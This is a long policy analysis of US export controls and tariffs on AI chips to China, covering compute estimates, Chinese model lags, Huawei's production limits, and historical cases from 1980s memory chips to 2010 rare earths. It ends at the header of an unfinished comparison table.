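China's earlier plans make it even harder to know what would have happened without controls. Beijing adopted a national chip plan in 2014 and the Made in China 2025 programme a year later, well before the main restrictions. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have switched to domestic chips since 2022, most visibly for older types. But China's capacity to make older chips had been growing four times as fast as world demand since 2014, and the American controls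 mostly don't cover those chips.

TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that about 60% of the companies going public in 2026 contribute to China's self-sufficiency, up from 41% in 2022. The controls probably contributed to the increase, but the share was already high before the strictest of them took effect, which suggests that older policy played a part here too.

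China's dependence on American science may also have been falling anyway. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* traces the scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers use them in papers, and suggests that losing access to American science might not hold China back. But a Chinese company that doesn't need American papers may still be unable to make advanced chips without foreign equipment.

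Washington also tends to restrict the companies that Beijing subsidizes. Hayakawa and Yang found that companies with larger government subsidies were more likely to end up on the Entity List. They matched companies by past subsidies to correct for this, but could not match them by planned future subsidies. If Beijing already planned to give the listed companies more money, a comparison would wrongly attribute some of the research funded by that money to the export controls.

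## Computing power and model performance in China under export controls

American chip controls are meant to limit Chinese developers' compute and, through it, the quality of their models. Researchers who have counted chips and compared models get results that seem to conflict: by late 2026 the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the best American models are only months ahead.

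### Export rules since 2022

Until autumn 2022, most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines for making them, to all of China. The rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) closed this loophole by dropping the connection-speed test. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to sell to companies headquartered in China, even if they operated elsewhere. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) restated this requirement in May 2026, which suggests some exporters had overlooked it.

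Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, a chip with much less processing power but fast memory. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American rules to more foreign-made equipment. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors use.

The Trump administration inherited the much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up licensing tiers for chip sales worldwide. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20 chip, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant them, which led to the revenue-sharing deal.

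A larger change followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Officials now consider each application on its merits. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) notes that the 25% import duty also applies.

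The rule also caps a chip's shipments to China at half the number shipped to users in the United States. This almost certainly rules out the largest sales that critics feared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. To export that many under the cap, Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s to American users, about as many chips of all kinds as it is making in 2026.

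### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. A Chinese company can train its model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre without the chips entering China. The bureau issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect three days later.

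The rule's first main part depends on who uses the chips. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, to any country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies or companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the threshold when it provides about 760 of them to such customers. In March 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance was working on a Malaysian project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200 chips, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls.

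Linked data centres count as one. The control also applies to later changes, so a data centre that opens with only American customers needs a licence before it takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The second part requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction. Shipments to a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers therefore need a licence only under the second part, while shipments to a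 Norwegian data centre with a large Chinese customer need one only under the first.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, calls the new rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

### How much compute each country has

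Researchers compare the computing power of different chips in H100 equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and a chip that does half as many calculations a second counts as half an H100. This measure does not account for differences in memory, software or the connections between chips, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips have ended up. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States, roughly seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes chips made in China. Customs records are imperfect evidence because they list goods and their value, not calculations per second, and because smugglers have reason to misdescribe what they ship.

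A rough check using two other figures also puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 10%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has about 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, so the world has about 20 million. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. On these figures, Google alone has about two and a half times as much AI compute as China.

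All of those numbers come from one organisation, but an official Chinese total is similar. China's computing capacity reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025, according to the Internet Governance Project. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and an H100 does about one petaflop of 16-bit calculations. If the Chinese total counts 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. That is slightly below the 2 million figure, and official statistics may miss some of the smuggled chips.

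Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China. They estimate that its AI hardware can draw up to 286 megawatts and that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Images of buildings don't show which chips are inside or how many work, so estimates for a single site are also uncertain.

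### What limits China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate each company's total compute by multiplying the number of chips it makes by the performance of each. They estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as many as Nvidia's B300. On these estimates, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

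Other estimates are lower. David Feith, in a text for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips from Huawei in 2026, against 6.89 million from Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that even if Huawei's production increased a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's |
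|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Under 4% |
| Feith | 2026 | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2027 | Under 0.5%, as implied by its hundredfold comparison |
| Epoch AI, if China gets no foreign memory | 2028 | About 1% |

The estimates differ severalfold, partly because they cover different years and partly because Huawei does not publish its output. But Huawei is far behind even by the highest estimate.

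The first limit on Huawei is chipmaking machines. China cannot buy the lithography machines that print the densest circuits, and Somala and Bye don't expect it to produce its own before 2030. SMIC therefore fits fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC. Huawei can make up for this with larger chips, but larger chips have lower yields (a smaller share of them work). Suppose defects fall at random and 70% of chips of a certain size have none. A chip twice as large works only if both halves are free of defects, so the yield is 70% of 70%, or 49%.

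High-bandwidth memory may limit Chinese AI chip production more than the supply of processors does. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and projected shipments of 805,000 for 2025. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC, so these figures are a poor measure of what SMIC could produce. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months, after which memory would constrain production more than processors. Epoch AI also expects Chinese memory production to grow too slowly to close the gap with Nvidia.

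Huawei plans to compensate by connecting 8,192 chips in a single system, while Nvidia connects 72 in a rack. Huawei cannot give every chip in such a large system a fast link to every other, so distant chips exchange data more slowly. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

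These limits are the best evidence that targeted restrictions work. The controls deny China machines and memory that it has so far been unable to replace, and they affect every AI chip it tries to make.

### Leakage

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. That leaves about 1.3 million that China bought legally or made itself. China's total would be 1.6 million with the low smuggling estimate and 2.9 million with the high one, so the American lead could be anywhere from fivefold to ninefold.

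Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an October article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, relayed a South China Morning Post report that rented compute would amount to about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule. Including rented compute, Chinese companies can use about 3 million H100 equivalents.

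How much the controls have achieved depends on how many Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. If they would have bought 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, the controls denied them 3.7 million, and they recovered about 45% of that through leakage. If they would have bought only 3 million, leakage has already made up for the whole loss.

Smaller budgets might have limited Chinese companies' computing power even without export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But a company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to budget for them, so Alibaba's planned spending may partly reflect the controls.

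Rhodium Group projects how much the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute Chinese companies can use would change under looser and stricter controls. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies are allowed to rent American chips from large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the US government stops H200 sales and enforces the rules against smuggling and renting.

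| Policy | American lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

At any given rate of growth in Chinese production, stricter controls leave the United States further ahead. Opponents reply that strict controls make Chinese production grow faster. In the case most favourable to them, production grows fast under strict controls and slowly under loose ones. The American lead would still be larger in 2027 under strict controls, and would be fivefold in 2030 under either policy. For loose controls to produce the larger lead by 2030, they would have to slow Chinese production by more than Rhodium's scenarios assume. But a lasting difference in production would matter more if the race continued well beyond 2030.

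### How far Chinese models trail

A common measure of the lag is the time between an American model reaching a score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. If an American model scores 70% in January and a Chinese model does so in August, the lag is seven months. The result depends on the test, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on popular ones.

Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones, with a clear American lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the lead at seven months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. Parekh (2026),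 in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes this as up from a lag of three to six months. The nine-month figure is more a forecast of the effect of tighter restrictions than a result of testing.

Scores can make the gap look even smaller. The website *US vs China* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found the top American model only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the top Chinese one, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. That comparison uses the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes on pairs of answers. Two models can get similar votes on everyday questions but perform quite differently on a programming task that takes hours.

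Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. These statements deserve some weight because admitting a lack of equipment does not usually win a company customers or investors. However, it may win government support, and it gives the company an excuse if its next model disappoints.

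### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

One interpretation is that the export controls are holding Chinese models back, as the gap in compute shows. Another is that Chinese developers have found substitutes for chips, such as better algorithms, copying from American models, or rented compute. The short lag in model performance seems to favour the second interpretation, but people can easily overestimate the lag that a sevenfold gap in compute should cause.

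Let R be the American lead in compute. Let G be how many times the effective compute behind the best models grows each year, counting both additional chips and better algorithms. If Chinese developers use equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their compute to their best models, then:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

| American lead in compute (R) | Lag if effective compute grows 4-fold a year | Lag if it grows 10-fold a year |
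|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 12 times | 22 months | 13 months |

With tenfold growth, a lag of seven to nine months is only slightly shorter than the compute gap predicts, so substitutes need not have shortened it much. With fourfold growth, they would have to have cut the expected lag by about half. The growth rates in the table are only illustrative, but when AI improves quickly, even a large lead in compute amounts to a short lead in time.

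AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that no single company has most of a country's compute. It estimates that OpenAI has 5% to 10% of the world total and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could narrow the gap between its leading developer and America's by concentrating its chips in one project, even if the gap between the two countries stayed the same.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but argues that better algorithms have made chips a weaker choke point, citing DeepSeek's success with careful memory management and synthetic training data. China's open approach to AI may weaken that choke point further. Most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to use and adapt, and Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that wide use leads to further improvement and keeps China close to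 the frontier despite its shortage of chips.

The America First Policy Institute prefers a different explanation, distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. It argues that the steady lag of a few months since early 2025 fits a cycle in which Chinese developers copy each new American model and then release their own. Distillation probably helps, but the steady lag is weak evidence for it, because the formula above also gives a steady lag whenever the compute ratio and the rate of progress stay the same.

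The explanations make different predictions for 2027:

| What mainly determines the lag | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Compute inside China | The lag grows if the compute gap widens and shrinks if China buys many H200s |
| Better algorithms | The lag hardly changes when China loses access to foreign compute and American models' answers |
| Distillation | The lag grows once American developers block copying, even if Chinese compute stays the same |
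| Rented compute | The lag grows some months after the February 2027 licence deadline |

Only the second explanation gives Washington much reason to abandon chip controls. If rented compute or distillation has kept Chinese models close to American ones, the remedy may be to end those loopholes, as the AI company Anthropic recommends. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also benefit commercially.

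The lag in 2027 will be an imperfect test. Parekh notes that the American government and AI companies acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time in November 2026, so a longer lag would not show which measure had mattered. Models released early in 2027 will also have begun training before the restrictions.

The controls have probably reduced Chinese computing power, since China is short of machines and memory and its developers complain about the lack of chips. How much this has delayed Chinese models is less certain. A delay of several months fits the evidence, but the United States also had more money and a head start, and nobody has separated the effects of those advantages from the effect of the controls.

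### China's limits on buying Nvidia chips

In addition to the American export controls, Beijing restricts what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. Camba reported that Beijing has also signalled limits on the H200. In November 2026, ten months after Washington had opened the way for H200 sales, Nvidia assumed in its forecast that it would earn no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres. Beijing's limits may explain much of that assumption, though the American licence conditions are also demanding.

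These limits are a targeted import restriction meant to build a domestic chip industry, which is also the aim of the tariffs Lutnick wants. They make work harder for Chinese developers. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so developers need two Ascend 950s to replace each H200, and they must also adapt their software to them.

The infant-industry argument fits this case poorly in one respect, because a shortage of machines and memory, not customers, limits Huawei's output. In the short run, restricting Nvidia chips lowers China's compute without raising Huawei's production. The restrictions are more likely to help Huawei through software and investment. Developers who must use its chips will find and fix faults in its software, and suppliers can build factories knowing that Nvidia will not take their customers.

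Beijing has a similar policy for chipmaking machines. Since December 2025, chipmakers that want approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to the Internet Governance Project. Chinese toolmakers had less than 15% of the home market before the American controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. They have progressed most in etching and in depositing thin layers, where they have about 40%. Yet China's imports of such equipment have reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level a decade earlier, because Chinese chipmakers still buy abroad what they cannot get at home. The American share of these imports fell from 23% to 9% over that decade.

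Rhodium Group describes both countries as practising self-denial. Beijing gives up American chips to become self-sufficient, and American supporters of controls give up Chinese revenue to protect the American lead. The two policies reinforce each other for now, since China's import limits also keep American chips out of Chinese data centres. They conflict over the longer run, because Chinese self-sufficiency would end the American choke point.

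### US tariffs and Chinese AI

No published study appears to have found an effect of US tariffs on China's compute or the quality of its models. The closest evidence comes from Ma, Ma and colleagues, who found that Chinese companies more exposed to US tariffs filed fewer patents, but their study covers exporters in general.

Tariffs are unlikely to have a large effect on China's computing power or model performance. Chinese AI developers sell access to their models over the internet or give the models away, and neither is subject to customs duties. The most important chips are shipped to China, so an ordinary American import tariff doesn't apply to them. The duty on H200s that pass through the United States is an exception, but it affects few sales because of Beijing's limits. Tariffs could still have an indirect effect by reducing the Chinese government's revenue or the profits of companies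 such as Huawei's suppliers, but the Chinese state could make up the money.

### Is the best model what matters?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most from a new technology by using it throughout its economy. On this view, which the Internet Governance Project and Chatham House share, a few months' lead in model performance matters less than how many factories, hospitals and offices use a good model. Many of these uses don't need a frontier model, so a country with fewer advanced chips can still do well.

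China's cheap, open models suit this kind of competition. By March 2026, developers around the world had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong. American chips help these models spread. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American-built data centres and cloud services also host Chinese models. Export controls can limit the chips a Chinese company trains on, but they do little to stop a Brazilian bank from running the finished model on Nvidia chips that a cloud company already owns.

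Other evidence makes China's lead in use less certain. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free models explain part of the difference, so revenue understates how much people use Chinese AI, but customers also pay more for models that do more valuable work. Every answer a model gives also requires compute, so a shortage of chips limits how many users a Chinese company can serve.

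The strongest objection to Ding's view is that AI may differ from earlier technologies because it can help build its own successor. If AI models soon design better models without human help, a lead of several months could become decisive before either country had spread the older models through its economy. Rhodium Group treats this as the fundamental question in the dispute over controls. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls expect this turning point soon, while Jensen Huang expects AI to keep developing normally.

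If Ding is right, broad American tariffs on AI hardware look worse, because they raise costs for the ordinary businesses whose use of AI would decide the race. Ding's argument most directly supports spending on training, electricity and networks, which neither tariffs nor targeted restrictions provide. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) similarly counts makers of gas turbines, older chips and telecom equipment as part of the competition, alongside makers of AI chips and models.

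## Earlier uses of both instruments

The American controls on AI chips date from 2022 and the tariff on them from 2026, so nobody can yet observe their long-run effects. Governments used similar instruments in earlier contests over memory chips, computer screens, computers, satellites and rare earths, and the decades since help in judging the results.

### Memory chips, 1986–1991

In the early 1980s Japanese companies came to dominate the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. American chipmakers accused them of dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) and accused Japan of keeping foreign chips out. By the end of 1985, after a worldwide slump, only two American companies, Texas Instruments and Micron, still made DRAM for sale to others. The US government wanted Japan to raise its export prices and buy more foreign chips.

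Irwin (1996), in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry*, doubts that the Japanese companies were selling at a loss. The only company that supplied verifiable profit figures for an older memory chip had made money on it. But Japan settled in July 1986 to avoid American duties averaging about 40% on newer memory chips. Under the agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on its costs. In a secret letter, Japan also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

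Price floors work badly for memory chips because production costs fall fast. If a chip costs $3 to make in spring and $2 by autumn, a floor based on the spring figure keeps its price 50% too high. The first floors relied on old data, and by late September the American price of a common memory chip had almost doubled. Prices in Asia stayed low, and dealers reportedly drove chips across the border from Canada and Mexico. About 25,000 chips fit in the boot of a car, so a price gap of $2 per chip made one trip worth $50,000.

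Japan's trade ministry tried to enforce the agreement by pressing companies to produce less, but some ignored it. In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs hurt the big Japanese chipmakers, which also made electronics, but cost American buyers little because officials had chosen goods that other suppliers could mostly replace. The tariffs worked as a threat, and the chipmakers then followed the ministry's instructions more closely. By November Washington had lifted the portion imposed over dumping.

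But the price floors mostly enriched the companies that Washington wanted to restrain. The price of the same memory chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later. Strong demand explains most of the increase, but the Japanese production cuts added to it. Japanese companies made about $1.2 billion in profit on the next generation of memory chips in 1988. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, adds that the floors did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

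Irwin cites a rough estimate by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion. Foreign chipmakers gained $835 million of that and American chipmakers $260 million. The American chip industry gained about 2,300 jobs, at a cost to buyers of more than $500,000 per job.

Texas Instruments and Micron did well, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. But no other American company returned to DRAM. Several American companies planned a joint venture to make it, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few companies would invest or promise to buy its chips. Higher prices also helped Samsung and Hyundai of South Korea enter the market sooner. Hyundai's chip business later became SK hynix, so the agreement probably helped all three companies that now make high-bandwidth memory for AI, two of which are foreign.

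American computer makers eventually organised against the price floors, and the two governments dropped them in 1991 but kept the market-share target. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing that year, Senator Max Baucus, who supported the agreement, said it had stopped dumping but the foreign share was still far short of the target. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5% before the agreement to 20.2% in late 1992. Irwin attributes the rise to pressure from the Japanese ministry and a greater American sales effort in Japan.

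Some Japanese companies opened production lines in the United States to escape the price floors, which supports Lutnick's view that trade barriers can attract factories. But Branstetter (2024) points out in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* that chipmaking as a whole kept moving to Asia. Branstetter attributes the American recovery of the 1990s to chip design, software and skilled immigrants, and recommends issuing up to 500,000 skilled-worker visas a year to stay ahead of China.

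A broad chip tariff today would also burden a much larger American industry that buys chips. But it would be less likely to enrich a foreign rival, because American companies design most AI chips made in Taiwan. For the same reason, few American chip designers need the protection.

### Flat-panel screens, 1991–1993

The 1987 tariff on Japanese laptops gave some Japanese companies a reason to assemble laptops in the United States. In 1991 Washington removed that tariff and imposed a duty on screens, which encouraged those companies to move assembly elsewhere.

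Several small American screen makers had asked for the duty in 1990, hoping that protection from Japanese prices would help them raise money for mass production. *Strategies and Policies for the Domestic Flat Panel Display Industry* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes how the Commerce Department then divided the screens into four types and treated them differently.

| Type of screen | Share of the value of Japanese screens imported in 1990 | Duty from 1991 |
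|---|---|---|
| Passive-matrix liquid crystal and plasma | Over 75% | None |
| Active-matrix liquid crystal, the best for colour laptops | About 15% | 62.7% |
| Electroluminescent, used mainly in specialised equipment | Under 5% | 7% |

Tech Monitor reported that the duty applied to imported screens but not to finished laptops containing them. A screen could make up half the cost of a laptop. If a laptop cost $2,000 to make, including $1,000 for its active-matrix screen, a company that assembled it in the United States owed $627 in duty on the screen, while one that assembled it abroad owed only the ordinary 4% tariff on computers, or about $80.

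Computer makers responded quickly. Apple's supplier sent its screens to Apple's plant in Ireland instead of the United States, Compaq moved production abroad from Texas, and Toshiba moved assembly of its active-matrix laptops back to Japan. No new American screen maker appeared, and no existing one substantially increased production. A modern factory cost at least $400 million, far more than the small companies that had asked for protection could afford.

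The damage was probably modest. Passive-matrix and plasma screens, which were not subject to the duty, made up over 98% of laptop screens in 1991, and the jobs that moved abroad were mostly in final assembly. But active-matrix screens were the fastest-growing part of the market, so the companies were also deciding where to assemble their future models.

Commerce repealed the 62.7% duty in June 1993. The Office of Technology Assessment says that the only American maker of these screens, under new owners, had asked for the repeal. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Electroluminescent Flat Panel Displays From Japan* (2000) says instead that Commerce had found no more dumping. Commerce's notice describes a review of "changed circumstances", which fits the first explanation better. The duty on electroluminescent screens was still in force after a long court case, and in 2000 the commission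 voted to keep it for the benefit of Planar, the only American company still making them.

The tariff proposed for Taiwan in November 2026 has a milder version of the same flaw. It taxes some server parts but not complete servers, which gives companies an incentive to import complete servers instead of parts. Taxing complete servers as well would remove this incentive, but companies could then avoid the tariff by building data centres abroad.

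### Cold War controls on computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* presents CoCom's limits on computers as a forerunner of today's limits on AI chips.

The members disagreed about how strict the controls should be, and by the 1970s European governments wanted to sell computers to the East. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington kept Britain in the system by letting it export slower computers while strictly controlling faster ones. Nvidia's weaker chips for China were a similar compromise, though the pressure to sell them came from an American company.

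The Soviet Union bought and stole Western computer technology instead of creating its own, according to *Cold War Computer Arms Race*. In the late 1960s it decided to model its main family of computers on IBM's System/360. Copying saved research but kept the Soviet Union behind, because IBM developed newer machines in the meantime.

*Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the technology gap far more than anyone had expected, and that this hastened the collapse of communism. The controls were only part of the cause. Soviet factories had little competition and few civilian customers, so Soviet computing would probably have fallen behind even with free trade.

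Export controls also hurt American exporters. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* criticizes the American system for growing until about 40% of the country's industrial exports needed a licence, and for setting tighter limits than allied countries did. Allied companies could therefore make sales that their American competitors could not.

Of these cases, CoCom most resembles the controls on chipmaking machines, which also depend on several allied governments and apply to a technology that keeps improving. But China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was, because it has large private technology companies that compete with one another, it trades with the whole world, and its developers can rent foreign computers over the internet.

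### Satellites on the munitions list, 1999–2014

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral. Loral and Hughes, another American company, allegedly helped China find the causes of this failure and an earlier one. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles, and in 1998 it ordered the government to treat commercial satellites as weapons. From March 1999, satellite exporters needed licences from the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), even for sales to allies.

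The American share of the market then fell, but estimates of how much differ widely. The trade magazine Via Satellite (2000) counted new contracts. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* compared averages from before and after the change. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) quotes an Air Force study, and Breaking Defense quotes CSIS.

| Source | What it measures | American share before | American share after |
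|---|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | Contracts for large commercial satellites | 75% in 1995–1999 | 38% in the first seven months of 2000 |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% before 1999 | 50% |
| Air Force study, quoted by Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing | 63% in 1996–1998 | 41% in 2002–2005 |
| CSIS, quoted by Breaking Defense | Space commerce | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |

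Estimates of lost sales differ as much. Companies told the Air Force researchers that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $600 million a year. An industry association put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. Some individual losses are clear; for example, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that a Singapore company had cancelled a $450 million purchase of two American satellites. The State Department replied that it was already issuing licences much faster.

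Hoffner thinks people blame the controls for too much. The dot-com crash and the 2001 recession bankrupted several American satellite operators in the same years. Manufacturers record revenue at launch, often three or more years after the sale, so the high figures for 1996–1998 include many satellites sold under earlier ITAR controls. The American share recovered to 69% in 2013, while the controls were still in force.

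The delay between sale and launch does not affect Via Satellite's figures because they count contracts, which fell within about a year of the change. But seven months of orders is a small sample for such expensive products. The controls probably reduced American companies' sales somewhat in the early 2000s without doing the lasting harm the industry predicted.

The controls did not keep satellites from China. By early 2006 China had ordered more than six from European and Israeli companies and developed its own model, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. The French company Alcatel advertised a satellite without ITAR-controlled parts and doubled its market share between 1998 and 2004. But Congress had mainly wanted the controls to protect missile technology, and nobody appears to have measured whether they did. In 2014 the United States moved commercial satellites back to the civilian export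 list but kept the ban on selling them to China.

The November 2026 rule requires licences for AI chips bound for friendly countries such as Malaysia, which carries a similar risk. Buyers there have less choice than satellite buyers had, but American companies could still lose sales because of slow licensing if good alternatives to Nvidia's chips appear.

### China's rare-earth limits of 2010

In 2010 China cut its annual export quota for rare earths by 40%, from nearly 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000. It also briefly stopped exports to Japan during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, as *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025) recounts. Such a quota can put pressure on a foreign government and help domestic manufacturers by keeping their materials cheap while foreign competitors pay more.

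Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how foreign manufacturers responded. They worked out how much each industry depends on rare earths, used a language model to identify related patents, and combined both with data on productivity and trade. After 2010, the industries that depended most on rare earths increased their related innovation and their exports relative to other industries.

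When rare earths become more expensive, using less of them becomes more profitable. If a motor contains $10 worth of rare earths, a design that halves the amount saves $5. If the price rises fivefold, the same design saves $25, which may be enough to pay for the research. In a model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, these improvements made up for the economic losses from China's restrictions. The restrictions therefore helped some of the foreign industries that they had put at a disadvantage.

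The comparison between industries cannot measure effects that all of them shared. Foreign manufacturers learned to use rare earths more efficiently, but they still depended on China, which refined more than 91% of the world's supply in 2024, so its 2025 controls could hurt them again. Refining is dirty and difficult, and lower prices after the crisis gave private companies little reason to build plants elsewhere.

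Chinese AI developers have a similar reason to get more out of each chip. But while a motor needs only a limited amount of magnet material, an AI developer that doubles its efficiency can still use more chips to train a better model. Efficiency therefore reduces the harm of a chip shortage but doesn't end it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Alternative to the taxed or restricted good | Did allies join? | Pace of the technology | Did it raise the cost of an input at home? |
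|---|---|---|---|---|
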